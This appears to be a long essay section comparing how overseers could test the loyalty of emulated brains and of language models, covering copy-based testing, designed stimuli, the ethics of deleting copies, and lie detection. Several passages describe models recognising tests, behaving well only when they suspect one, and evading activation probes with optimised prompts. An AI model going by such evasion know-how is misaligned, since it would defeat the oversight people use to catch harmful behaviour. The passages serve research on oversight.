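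Internal readings have not replaced behavioural evidence. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards tend to use interpretability tools on questions with no known answer, and that most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust them.

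### Known answers in people and networks

Research on human lie detection also has few cases of real deception, because most participants lie with the experimenter's permission. A network told to play a dishonest character may be in a similar position. A network with a planted aim is a better test, because the aim can persist through conversations that never mention it, but researchers still chose the aim and wrote the training material.

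Researchers can run far more tests on networks than on people, and can make better comparisons. Andrew Kozel's experiment with staged sabotage had 24 participants, while Sheshadri and colleagues could audit 56 networks 16 times with each tool. They could also compare each network with its version from before training. No experimenter could ethically give a volunteer a lasting wish to betray an employer, then compare the volunteer's brain with an earlier recording. Both kinds of research need innocent cases as much as guilty ones, because false alarms would otherwise go unnoticed. Kozel's test flagged most of the innocent people, and the team in the sandbagging game flagged all three innocent networks in the first phase.

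## Experiments possible on a brain that can be copied and controlled

Researchers can audit a network hundreds of times because it is software, which they can copy, reset and alter. An emulation would be software too, but it would lack the design features that also make networks easy to study.

### What makes networks easier to study

Chris Olah, who studies the insides of artificial networks, listed six advantages over neuroscience in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021).

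| What researchers can do with a network | With a living brain | With an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Record every neuron's response to any number of stimuli | A small sample of neurons and stimuli | Yes, if they can pay for the running time |
| Read every weight | At best a connectome, without the weights | Yes, as accurately as the scan recovered them |
| Study fewer distinct neurons, because many share the same weights | No | No |
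| Construct an input that strongly excites a chosen neuron | Only with the help of a model | Yes, but spikes make it harder |
| Switch off or edit any neuron or connection | Some groups of neurons, mostly in animals | Yes |
| Work on exactly the same specimen as everyone else | No | Yes, from a shared saved state |

Weight sharing is the clearest advantage of artificial networks that an emulated brain lacks. An image-recognition network typically applies the same small detector at every position in a picture, so a researcher who understands the detector in one place understands it everywhere. Olah estimates that this can reduce the number of distinct neurons in the early stages of vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. Neighbouring neurons in a brain may do similar jobs, but each has its own weights. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, compared with about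 1,000 distinct ones in the early layers of the network InceptionV1. At one minute per neuron, someone working without a break would need about 285 years to look at every neuron in that area.

Researchers could all study the same emulated brain, which would be a large gain over ordinary brains. Olah and his colleagues all know that the InceptionV1 unit numbered 4c:447 detects cars, and each new finding builds on the units they already understand. Neuroscientists can't do this, because no two brains have the same neurons and researchers eventually lose access to the ones they record. With an emulation, laboratories around the world could catalogue the neurons of one saved state, though each laboratory would also hold a copy of somebody's memories.

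### Building a stimulus from noise

It is often hard to tell what a neuron responds to. One that seems to detect dogs' heads may only detect ears or fur. Researchers who have a network can start from random noise and repeatedly change it to excite the neuron more:

s_new = s + η · ∂a/∂s

Here s is the list of pixel values, a is the neuron's activation, and η sets the size of each step. The derivative ∂a/∂s gives the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the activation fastest. If the final picture shows a whole dog's head, the neuron responds to heads, and if it shows only an eye, the neuron probably responds to eyes. Researchers usually add constraints to keep the picture from becoming meaningless texture, which can affect the result.

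Spikes interfere with this procedure. If a neuron fires 12 times in response to a picture, slightly brightening one pixel will usually leave the count at 12, so the derivative is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the pixel. At a few points, the same small change adds a whole spike. Engineers can replace this jump with a smooth curve when they calculate the derivative, but the result is then approximate, and its errors can build up over many steps. Half a second of emulated vision takes 5,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The simplest version of the calculation stores the full state at each step, which would take 20 exabytes, though engineers could store fewer states and recompute the rest.

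An overseer could also do without derivatives by trying many random variations and keeping the best. At Binder's central estimate of $40,000 an hour, showing an emulation one picture for half a second would cost about $5.60, so 10,000 attempts for a single neuron would cost about $56,000. The overseer would have to reset the emulation before each attempt, or its synapses would tire and it would start to learn the pictures.

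### Designed stimuli in living brains

Neuroscientists already design stimuli for real neurons by optimising them on a digital twin, a model trained to predict each neuron's responses. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording from thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. Overnight, they trained the twin and used it to create new images. The next day, they showed the mice these images while recording from the same neurons.

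For each neuron, the researchers made the image that the model predicted would excite it most. They then made 20 more that looked as different from one another as possible but should still produce at least 85% of the response to the best image. In 500 neurons from eight mice, these varied images produced 75% of that response on average. They also revealed what the researchers describe as a new arrangement, in which many neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view but responded to almost any piece of a particular texture in the other. Optimised stimuli can therefore reveal structure that nobody knew to look for, which partly answers the worry that a complete record is useless without a hypothesis.

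Ordinary images would rarely have revealed it. When Ding and colleagues ran over 41 million patches of natural images through the model, only 0.006% produced responses as strong as the designed images did. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 patches has a 94% chance of containing no such patch. An overseer who tests the payments clerk only in ordinary situations could also miss an unusual situation that leads the clerk to steal.

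Olah points out that when a model stands in for the brain, a designed image may contain details that excite the model's neurons but that the real neuron doesn't need. Ding's group reduced this doubt by showing that random alterations of the best image, matched for how much they changed it, excited the neurons much less. An overseer could avoid the problem by optimising stimuli directly on an emulation's own neurons, unless the aim was to learn about the person who was scanned.

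The approach has also worked in people and monkeys. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) designed images for five regions of the human visual system and tested them on four people in an fMRI scanner. Four of the five regions responded more strongly to the images designed for them than to the other images. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a model to choose where to stimulate the visual cortex of living primates, and the model's predictions were associated with the resulting shifts in the animals' behavioural responses.

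Researchers can sometimes produce a neural pattern without its usual stimulus. People and mice see certain broken shapes as having continuous edges, known as illusory contours. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* describes using light to activate the mouse neurons that respond to such an edge. The surrounding neurons then completed the pattern that normally represents the edge, even though the mouse was looking at nothing. Activating neurons that respond to the real parts of the shape did not have this effect in the same area. The experiment shows that the edge-responsive neurons help to cause the pattern, which a recording alone could not have shown. An overseer could run the same kind of experiment on any neurons in an emulation.

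Most digital twins are poor substitutes for experiments on the circuit itself. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) notes that researchers can measure every part of a twin, but that the twin doesn't model the cortex at the level of circuits. Removing a unit from the twin therefore may not correspond to removing any neuron from the mouse.

### Switching neurons on in a fly

Models that represent a circuit's neurons and synapses are better suited to such experiments. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* describes an early model of 45,000 neurons in one layer of the mouse visual cortex. The model reproduced some of the effects of controlling neurons with light, but its builders wired it by general rules of connectivity, so its neurons did not correspond to individual neurons in a mouse. In a model built from a connectome, each neuron corresponds to a real one,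 so researchers can make the same intervention on the model and on an animal and compare the results. They have done this with the whole-brain fly model, which Eon Systems later connected to a simulated body.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues studied MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis when a fly is about to feed. They activated 106 types of neuron in their model of the fly brain, one at a time, to see which made MN9 fire. They then bred flies in which light could activate the same types, and watched for the movement.

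| | Real flies extended the proboscis | Real flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted it would extend | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting no movement every time would have been right for 92. More informatively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that produce the movement and wrongly predicted movement for only one other type. The wiring was essential to this success. With the real connection weights, activating the sugar-sensing neurons always made MN9 fire, but after the researchers shuffled the weights, it did so in only 1 of 100 simulations.

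The fly model's mistakes show how experiments on an emulation could mislead. One type of neuron, Phantom, triggers feeding in real flies, probably by silencing a second neuron that inhibits a third. In the model, every neuron is inactive until something excites it, so silencing one has no effect. Another type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. An overseer who switched off neurons in an emulation with similar gaps could confidently draw the wrong conclusion about what motivates the person.

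### A loyalty test on copies

Shulman's staged situations could become a controlled experiment. The overseer saves the payments clerk's state, starts 1,000 copies from it, and gives each copy a different hour at work. In some runs a colleague mentions that the logs are off, and in others the clerk learns this from an error message. The overseer also varies how much money is in the account, who would suffer from the loss, and how badly the clerk needs the money. The overseer records each run and then returns to the saved state, so no copy remembers an earlier test.

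Suppose none of the copies steals. If the true rate of theft in situations of this kind is p, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. The overseer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. For other numbers of runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, as long as there are more than about 30.

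A rate of 0.3% may still be far too high. If 1,000 copies of the clerk each met one such opportunity a day, they could commit three thefts a day even though the test found none. To lower the limit to one in a million, the overseer would need about three million runs without a theft.

The calculation also requires the runs to differ. An exact replay always gives the same result, so repeating one run a thousand times adds nothing. Changing only the random numbers helps a little, because it shows how much chance affects what the clerk does in one situation. But if the overseer runs each of ten situations a hundred times, and the clerk is consistent within each situation, the thousand runs give only ten separate results. The 95% limit on the share of situations in which the clerk would steal is then 26%.

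However many runs the overseer does, they put no limit on how often the clerk would steal in situations they don't include. If the clerk would steal only when a particular friend asked for help, and no run included the friend, the thousand clean results would not reveal this. Even sampling from the right population can easily miss rare circumstances. One that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 working hours has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 random hours. The overseer should therefore include many more temptations than the clerk would normally meet, and calculate a separate limit for each kind.

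Overseers could also search for a situation that makes the clerk steal, much as Ding and colleagues searched for images that excite a neuron. They would begin with the runs in which a copy hesitated longest over the unguarded account, vary those, and repeat. This is more likely than random sampling to find a hidden weakness, but a failed search doesn't yield a percentage, since someone more inventive might have succeeded. The search should also avoid extreme pressure. Nearly everyone has a breaking point, so an overseer who gets a theft by threatening the clerk's family has learned little about its loyalty.

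The overseer can run the same brain state twice, changing only whether the logs are on, so any difference in brain activity must come from that change. Studies of human intentions can't include this comparison, which is informative whether or not a copy steals. If a copy does steal, the overseer knows that it formed the intention and can go back through the recording to see when. Such recordings could be good training examples for a decoder. A clerk who rarely steals would provide few of these examples, and one who never steals would provide none, which makes it harder to train the decoder on an honest clerk.

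### If the clerk suspects a test

An overseer controls everything an emulation sees and hears, so it can stage events far more convincingly than an employer could for a human. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that repeatedly makes an emulation called Emma believe she has escaped into the real world, gives her false opportunities to copy herself or kill her enemies, and then erases her memory.

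But a clerk that knows it is an emulation knows that overseers can do this. Suppose a disloyal clerk behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 900 of 1,000 runs. Only the other 100 runs then provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper limit on its rate of theft rises from 0.3% to about 3%. If it always suspects a test, the runs put no limit on what it would do in a situation it believed to be real. All the copies start with the same beliefs, so if the saved clerk is suspicious, they probably all are.

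Read access may help the overseer leave out runs in which the clerk suspected a test. The overseer can tell some copies that they are in a test, convince others that they are not, and use these labelled examples to train a decoder that could detect the belief in other runs. This would work only if a suspicion that the clerk forms by itself resembles one that the overseer has planted. The same condition applies to language models, which sometimes recognise a test without saying so.

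Suspicion can also make a working clerk safer. Bradley and Saad describe leaving an emulation unsure, even after its release, whether it is still in training. Suppose the clerk thinks there is a probability t that an opportunity is staged. It would gain G from a real theft, and lose L if it fell for a staged one. If it is purely self-interested and expects to get away with a real theft, it will steal only if

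(1 − t)G > tL

At t = 0.9, the gain would have to be more than nine times the loss. This keeps the clerk honest but doesn't show that it is loyal, and it stops working if the clerk finds proof that an opportunity is real.

### What the runs would cost

A thousand one-hour runs would cost $40 million at Binder's central estimate, with a range of $20 million to $80 million. Running them all at once would require about 20 million H100 chips, while doing them one after another, with enough chips for one emulation, would take six weeks. Three million such runs would cost $120 billion.

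Longer plots are even harder to test for, because a clerk who waits a month for the auditor to go on leave would pass every one-hour test. Running one copy continuously for 30 days would cost about $29 million, so running a thousand copies would cost about $29 billion.

The overseer could save money by running one emulation through the morning and copying it six minutes before the opportunity arises. A thousand copies would cost $4 million plus the cost of the morning. But they would all have the same mood, recent conversations and amount of sleep, so the result would cover a narrower range of circumstances.

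The same test is much cheaper for a language model. A model that fits on eight H100 chips would cost $16 an hour to run at the price Binder assumes, so a thousand hours would cost $16,000 and three million hours would cost $48 million. The real cost would usually be lower, because the model can handle many conversations at once. Overseers can test a network in about 2,500 times as many situations for the same money, which is important when the danger lies in situations nobody has tried.

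### Virtual drugs and lesions

Suppose a copy of an emulated brain steals, and a decoder finds a group of neurons that became active just before the theft. These neurons might drive the theft, or they might only register fear of getting caught. The overseer can test this by replaying the minutes before the theft with different neurons switched off to see whether the copy still steals.

| Copy | What the overseer changes | Result if the neurons drive the theft |
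|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Steals again |
| B | Silences the suspect neurons | Does not steal but otherwise works normally |
| C | Silences an equal number of other active neurons | Steals |
| D | Silences the suspect neurons during an honest task | Works normally |

Researchers have run similar experiments on artificial networks. In one that Olah describes, removing certain features blinded a game-playing program to one kind of enemy but left its other skills intact. Copy D matters most because it guards against mistaking a general skill for something specific to one behaviour, an error that the microprocessor experiment exposed.

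The suspect neurons may be involved even if copy B still steals. When Shiu and colleagues silenced single neurons in the fly model, the effect on MN9 was generally greatest when the taste of sugar was weak. With a strong taste, other neurons could carry the signal. A strong motive to steal might likewise act through several routes in the brain. If the overseer activates the neurons in an honest copy and the copy then steals, this shows that the neurons can cause theft, but not that they would ever become active in the clerk without intervention.

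A virtual drug would change many neurons at once. The overseer could weaken the clerk's self-control, as alcohol does, and see whether it acted on wishes it normally hides. An emulation that lacks detailed chemistry could not simulate the drug itself, so engineers would have to guess which variables to alter and by how much. Shulman suggested imitating drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes to make emulations more productive, but expected most such changes to leave them impaired or mentally ill. Most changes made to test loyalty would presumably do the same.

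The stronger the drug, the less the overseer can learn from the test about the unaltered clerk, because people do things when drunk that they would never plan to do sober. The overseer could reduce this problem by making very small changes and checking that the copy's memory, habits and preferences stayed the same, but a change too small to alter anything else may also be too small to reveal a motive. If the overseer keeps an alteration because it seems to remove the temptation, the altered copy is a new clerk, and the tests on the old one don't apply to it.

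### If the copies are people

An experiment that deceives, confines and deletes a thousand copies is routine if the copies are only files, but an atrocity if they are people. Bradley and Saad use Emma's story to describe ten wrongs that overseers could easily commit while making an emulation safe. A loyalty test on copies would involve at least four of them. The staged office deceives the clerk, the sealed environment confines it, the recording is secret surveillance of its thoughts, and the reset destroys it. Using virtual drugs could also inflict suffering and brainwash the clerk. The remaining wrongs are creating someone for such purposes, exploiting their labour, stunting their abilities and denying them a political voice.

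These wrongs are hard to avoid without weakening the test as evidence, because the test is more convincing when the deception is more complete, and its statistical limit falls only with more copies.

Nobody knows whether an emulation would be conscious. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) summarizes Eric Mandelbaum's doubts, which include the possibility that consciousness depends on how brain cells convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation might need much finer detail to have any experiences. Bradley and Saad reply that certainty isn't necessary. They consider it reasonable to give at least a 50% probability to an emulation like Emma being conscious and having interests that matter morally. On current evidence, they consider it unreasonable to give less than a 1% probability to those interests being comparable to an ordinary human's. Even at 1%,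 a test on a thousand copies would carry a one in a hundred chance of deceiving and deleting a thousand people.

Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports the philosopher Anders Sandberg's view that researchers should treat emulated animals as if they could suffer like real ones, perhaps by giving them virtual painkillers or leaving out the parts of the brain that produce pain. But Bradley and Saad warn that disabling an emulation's capacity for pain would probably impair it. In a loyalty test, the overseer would then be testing an emulation whose fears and motives differ from those of the one that will do the work.

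Virtual lesions could also leave researchers with damaged emulations that they have no way to cure. According to MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*, Sandberg argues that if it would be wrong to end the life of a human in a certain condition, it would be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. Researchers might then have a duty to look after the damaged emulations, and if that included keeping them running, each would cost about $350 million a year. Storing them without running them would be far cheaper, but it isn't clear that indefinite storage is much better for them than deletion.

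### Deletion and consent

Deleting a copy might be less serious than killing a person. Live Science reports Sandberg's suggestion that emulations can have "partial deaths", in which they are destroyed and then restored from a backup, losing only their latest memories. On that view, resetting the clerk after an hour erases an hour of its memory. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys someone's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. A loyalty test is a harder case, because the deleted copy has had experiences that no surviving copy remembers.

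Bradley and Saad doubt that saving backups solves the problem. Someone would have to decide when to save them and make sure nobody later destroyed them, and restoring more copies means creating more people for the same doubtful purposes. They also reject making up for the harm with pleasure, because giving one copy a long holiday does not compensate another that the overseer has already deleted.

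Consent is the most promising reply. Shulman imagined emulations that agree to deletion because they share the group's aims. Bradley and Saad object that Emma could not consent to the process that formed her, since it began before she had a coherent mind. They add that consent has to be informed, which is difficult when the test depends on deception, and that it may lapse as her mind changes. They also think the standard for consent should be high because the treatment isn't for her benefit, and compare her treatment to donating a kidney to a stranger.

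Consent is easier to obtain for the payments clerk than for Emma, whose mind began as an average of thousands of scans. The clerk is a copy of one adult, who could agree before the scan to tests that copies would not recognise. Companies already test their staff with fake phishing emails, and employees can agree to this in general without knowing which emails are fake. The copies would remember having agreed, and if the person was well informed and free to refuse, the objection about deception would be much weaker.

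A volunteer can leave an ordinary experiment, but a copied brain that doesn't know it is in an experiment cannot ask to stop. Chomanski points out that creating an emulation puts it almost completely in someone else's power before it can accept or refuse, and argues that whether this is permissible depends mainly on the institutions that restrain whoever has that power. An independent body could watch for signs of distress and end a run when a copy would plausibly have withdrawn. There may also be things nobody can validly consent to. As Live Science reports, under current views on self-experimentation a person may not volunteer for a lethal experiment, and Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation with a backup should be allowed to.

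### Rules on mental privacy

Existing law protects the contents of human minds to some extent. India's Supreme Court has ruled out compulsory brain tests. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information it reveals, and in 2024 Colorado added neural data to the sensitive information its privacy law covers. Lawmakers wrote these rules for people with bodies, and no court has had to decide whether they apply to an emulation.

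If the law treated an emulation as a person, secretly reading its thoughts would probably be restricted at least as much as it is for humans. Even if the law treated the emulation as a file, it would still hold the private memories of the person scanned, including much that friends and relatives had told that person in confidence. Consent to emulation would therefore need to cover who may read those memories and for what purpose. These limits would be hard to enforce because anyone with access to the system could make an illicit copy, which Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, describes as an undetectable violation.

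### The same question for networks

In 2021 Olah counted "reduced moral murkiness" as a bonus of working on networks instead of animals, but added that people should think critically about when networks might deserve moral consideration. Bradley and Saad argue that some advanced successors to today's models will deserve it. Their example is an imagined system that keeps learning, has a body and senses, and maintains an internal picture of the world. Under several leading theories, such a system would have some chance of being conscious. Bradley and Saad cite a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin and colleagues, which concluded that no AI system of that time was conscious but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with the relevant features.

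The case for caution is weaker for a network than for an emulation, because a faithful emulation would copy the one kind of system that everyone agrees is conscious. But mistreatment of a network is harder to rule out because, as Bradley and Saad note, a mind unlike ours might suffer harms that humans can't recognise or even imagine. The low cost of testing networks would also multiply any wrong, since an overseer could deceive a network for 2,500 hours for the price of deceiving one emulation for an hour.

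## Whether familiarity with human minds makes a brain easier to read

An overseer with no training in neuroscience already knows a lot about how the payments clerk is likely to behave. If a colleague tells the clerk that the audit has moved to Thursday, the clerk will probably have the accounts ready by Wednesday night. People make such predictions in seconds, even about strangers, by working out what the other person believes and wants. Philosophers call this skill folk psychology. People have practised it on one another all their lives, but not on language models. Damon Binder doesn't take this practice into account in claiming that people can see more inside those models. But the practice is in predicting what people do, and an overseer reading an emulation would need to know what its neurons are doing.

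### What people already know about one another

Everyday psychology would help mainly by shortening the list of things to look for. A decoder needs about 23 bits of information from the brain to pick out one thought from ten million equally likely ones, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the overseer can use the clerk's situation to narrow the list to ten, the decoder needs only about 3.3 bits. The risk is that the list leaves out an unusual thought, such as a trusted clerk's first plan to steal. Decoders that rely on a language model carry the same risk.

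Brains also have a common layout. Nathan Helm-Burger, who spent years studying the brain, gives this as one of two reasons a brain is easier than a network to understand as a system. His example is the substantia nigra, a small structure deep in the brain that does a specific job in much the same place in everyone, and even in other species. An overseer examining a new emulation would know roughly where to find vision, movement and memory. In a network, training can put a function almost anywhere or spread it over several layers. The common layout is less useful for fine distinctions, since the detailed patterns differ from brain to brain.

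### Whether a brain could move a thought out of sight

Helm-Burger's other reason is that brains can't rewire themselves much. He thinks that someone whose brain a neuroscientist is monitoring through implanted electrodes could learn to feel less afraid, but couldn't hide the same fear by moving its activity to another part of the brain. He imagines a neuron the size of a house, with input branches around San Diego and an output fibre that ends in one neighbourhood of Manhattan. Either end can shift by a few buildings, but the fibre can't move to Washington. One objection is that an artificial neural network's connections are fixed too, and changing only their strengths can give it many different functions.

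Studies of injured adults mostly support Helm-Burger. Hunter Schone, Tamar Makin and colleagues (2025) scanned three people before an arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards, and found that the brain's map of the missing hand hardly changed. But brains are more flexible early in life. In people blind since childhood, the visual cortex responds to Braille, and Leonardo Cohen and colleagues (1997) caused reading errors by disrupting it with magnetic pulses. An overseer who assumed this region handles only sight would misread such a person's emulation.

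Hiding a thought would mean changing one's own brain activity on purpose, an ability researchers have studied in monkeys. Patrick Sadtler and colleagues (2014) let monkeys move a cursor with the activity of neurons in the motor cortex, then changed which patterns of activity produced which movements. Within hours, the monkeys adapted to changes that needed only their usual combinations of activity, but they did badly when they had to produce new combinations. Emily Oby and colleagues (2019) found that monkeys could learn new combinations after days of practice. In 2025, Oby's group reported that monkeys could not run a natural sequence of activity backwards, even when offered a reward.

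People can learn to change activity in a chosen part of the brain using feedback from a scanner, a technique called neurofeedback. Ai Koizumi and colleagues (2016) used a version of it on fear. They taught 17 people to fear coloured patterns by pairing them with electric shocks, then rewarded them whenever activity in their visual cortex happened to resemble the response to one of the patterns. Afterwards, that pattern made them sweat less and caused a weaker response in the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. The training had reduced the fear, as Helm-Burger said people could do, rather than hiding it.

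However, someone can hide a thought without moving it. Giorgio Ganis and colleagues (2011) used fMRI to tell whether people were concealing their own date of birth, and were right every time. They then taught the participants to make tiny finger and toe movements when they saw certain other dates, which made those dates stand out too. Accuracy fell to 33%. An overseer with read access could spot the commands to the fingers and toes, but a purely mental trick, such as recalling something alarming, would be harder to distinguish from a genuine reaction. Fear also doesn't depend on the amygdala alone. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2013) asked three people without working amygdalas to inhale air rich in carbon dioxide, and all three panicked.

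Networks seem to be worse than brains in this respect. Luke Bailey and colleagues (2024) searched for prompts that would make a language model behave harmfully while its activations looked harmless. These prompts could often cut the share of cases that a probe caught from 100% to 0%, while the model still complied 90% of the time. The researchers needed an optimisation program to find them. Lindsey (2026) found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models have weaker control over their activations when they are simply given an instruction. When told not to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, Claude represented the word less strongly than when told to think about it, but still more strongly than usual.

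On this evidence, Helm-Burger is probably right that a person could not move a thought out of sight within days. But the limits on rewiring come from living tissue, and an emulation is a program. Anyone able to edit the clerk's synapses could connect distant parts of the brain in a moment, so the overseer could rely on these limits only if nobody else, including the clerk, could make such edits.

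### Spikes, matrices and knowledge of the world

1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, argues that artificial neural networks are the most readable form of general intelligence anyone knows how to build. This is a reply to people who complain that a network is just an enormous table of numbers, as if a clearer design were available. Every general intelligence so far, 1a3orn points out, has consisted of a huge number of simple connected units, and some of the alternatives to artificial networks would be harder to read. For example, 1a3orn expects systems built from spiking neurons to be a nightmare to interpret, because those neurons don't work in step, whereas each layer of an artificial network finishes before the next begins.

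An emulation's log would contain the exact time of every spike, but the overseer would still have to decide which spikes belonged together. Spikes from two neurons may make a third fire if they arrive a few milliseconds apart, when the same spikes further apart would not. At 10,000 steps a second, a one-second thought spans 10,000 brain states, whereas a language model with 100 layers produces each token in 100 stages. 1a3orn also points out that reading the strength of a physical synapse could be a massive undertaking. This is a good argument that brains and brain-like hardware are hard to read, but it doesn't apply to an emulation, whose synapses are already numbers in a file.

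1a3orn attributes most of the remaining difficulty to what a model has learned. People can write about anything that exists or could exist, so any system that predicts text as well as GPT-4 has to represent an enormous amount about the world, whatever it is made of. Lillicrap and Kording made a similar point about balloons and clowns. If this is right, an adult's brain will be hard to interpret for the same reason. It might even be a little easier, because a person reads much less than a model is trained on. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on over 15 trillion tokens, about 1,500 times as many as the clerk could read in 57 years without stopping. But the clerk has also learned from a lifetime of seeing, touching and dealing with other people.

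Helm-Burger accepts what 1a3orn says about spikes and disagrees only about large-scale organisation, so both could be right. But an overseer looking for disloyalty needs the fine detail, where 1a3orn's argument is stronger. The overseer can't tell whether a plan is to empty an account or to protect it just from knowing that the prefrontal cortex helps to form plans.

Chris Olah gave a video talk to neuroscientists at the 2026 Cosyne conference in Lisbon. He asked the organisers not to publish the recording, but *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) gives one attendee's account. Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't explain the models, they probably can't explain brains either. He asked the audience to help. One person asked an openly hostile question, the audience applauded it, and people joked about the talk in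 the conference chat.

The attendee thinks Olah was right about the science but misjudged the audience, because many researchers who mainly wanted to study intelligent systems had already left for AI, and those who stayed want to understand animals. The applause is therefore weak evidence about which system is easier to read. Olah was also comparing networks with living brains, whereas an emulation would share most of the advantages he has listed for networks since 2021, such as access to every weight.

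### Knowing what people do without knowing how

People predicted one another for thousands of years before anyone knew that neurons existed, which shows how little everyday psychology depends on knowledge of the brain. The philosopher Paul Churchland (1981) complained that it had barely advanced since the ancient Greeks and could not explain sleep, memory or mental illness. Neuroscientists study mechanisms, and The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* credits them with a head start of many decades over people who study artificial networks. But the essay also says that many of the aspects of thought most relevant to safety are "poorly characterized", including how people simulate each other's minds to cooperate. An overseer would be familiar with the clerk's behaviour and the general layout of the brain, but not with how the brain produces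 loyalty.

Even predictions of behaviour can fail badly when the situation is unfamiliar. Stanley Milgram (1963) had an experimenter order volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Beforehand, Milgram described the set-up to 14 students, who guessed on average that about 1% of people would continue to the highest voltage. In the experiment, 26 of 40 did. Critics have since questioned how many of the volunteers believed the shocks were real, but the students still mispredicted what people would do.

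An emulated clerk's situation would be much stranger than that of Milgram's volunteers. Everyday psychology is based on people who each have one body and one future. Employers expect the threat of dismissal to deter theft, but that threat may do little to deter a copy that expects to be deleted on Friday. The copy might steal money for another copy to spend, or it might not care about the other copy, and no one has the experience to judge which is more likely.

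Speed would cause other problems. If the clerk ran at 1,000 times human speed, it would experience almost a week while waiting ten minutes for its overseer to answer a question. Overseers know roughly how people react to a week of silence from an employer, but not how they would react to a working life of such weeks. Overseers would also miss cues such as hesitation unless they slowed the clerk down.

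Everyday psychology would work better for some altered emulations than for others. Most people can recognise drunkenness, so they might notice if an emulation had the chemical errors that Binder worries about. But they have never met anyone like the heavily altered emulations in Shulman's 2012 paper, which could use familiar words and facial expressions for states that no human has been in.

### Trusting a familiar face

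People are poor at spotting lies, even when the liar is another ordinary person. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Police officers and other professionals did about as well as everyone else.

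This would be almost worthless as a loyalty test. If one clerk in a hundred were disloyal, a hit rate of 47% and a false alarm rate of 39% would mean that about 1.2% of the clerks the overseer flagged were disloyal, compared with 1% of all clerks. A pass would lower the chance of disloyalty only from 1% to about 0.9%. An overseer who believed every clerk would be right about 99% of them but would miss all the disloyal ones.

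Knowing someone well doesn't necessarily make their lies easier to detect. Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks (1986) studied dating couples and found that people in closer relationships were more confident that they could tell when their partner was lying. This confidence made them more inclined to believe their partner, and so less accurate. The same thing could easily happen to an overseer of an emulation, which might have the voice, memories and sense of humour of a person the overseer had worked with for years. Overseers can also misplace their trust in language models, which write like people, but they have at least heard many warnings about it.

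### Asking the mind what it intends

The simplest way to label an intention is to ask about it, but people's explanations of themselves need checking, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in a 1977 paper. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had affected their choice. In other experiments, people gave much the same reasons for their own behaviour as outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. The participants were probably applying everyday psychology to themselves.

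People will even justify choices they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often explained why they had preferred the face in their hand. Hall and colleagues (2012) then secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a survey of moral opinions. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

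Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers about what they are attending to, feeling and planning. They objected mainly to people's accounts of why they do things. So a sincere clerk could probably provide good labels for its present plans, but its labels for its motives would be much worse, as would its forecasts of what it would do if logging were turned off.

Researchers can check a language model's self-reports by planting a state in it and asking about it. Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to Claude's residual stream and asked whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, after receiving the pattern for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the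 ocean remained calm. When it succeeded, it often described how the thought felt, but Lindsey warns that it may have made up these details.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the trick with the photographs. Lindsey made the model's answer begin with an out-of-place word, "bread", and the model then described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the activations from before the answer, the model described the word as intentional. The model therefore seems to check its earlier state, which most people in the photograph experiment apparently did not do, but altering that state led it to give a false report.

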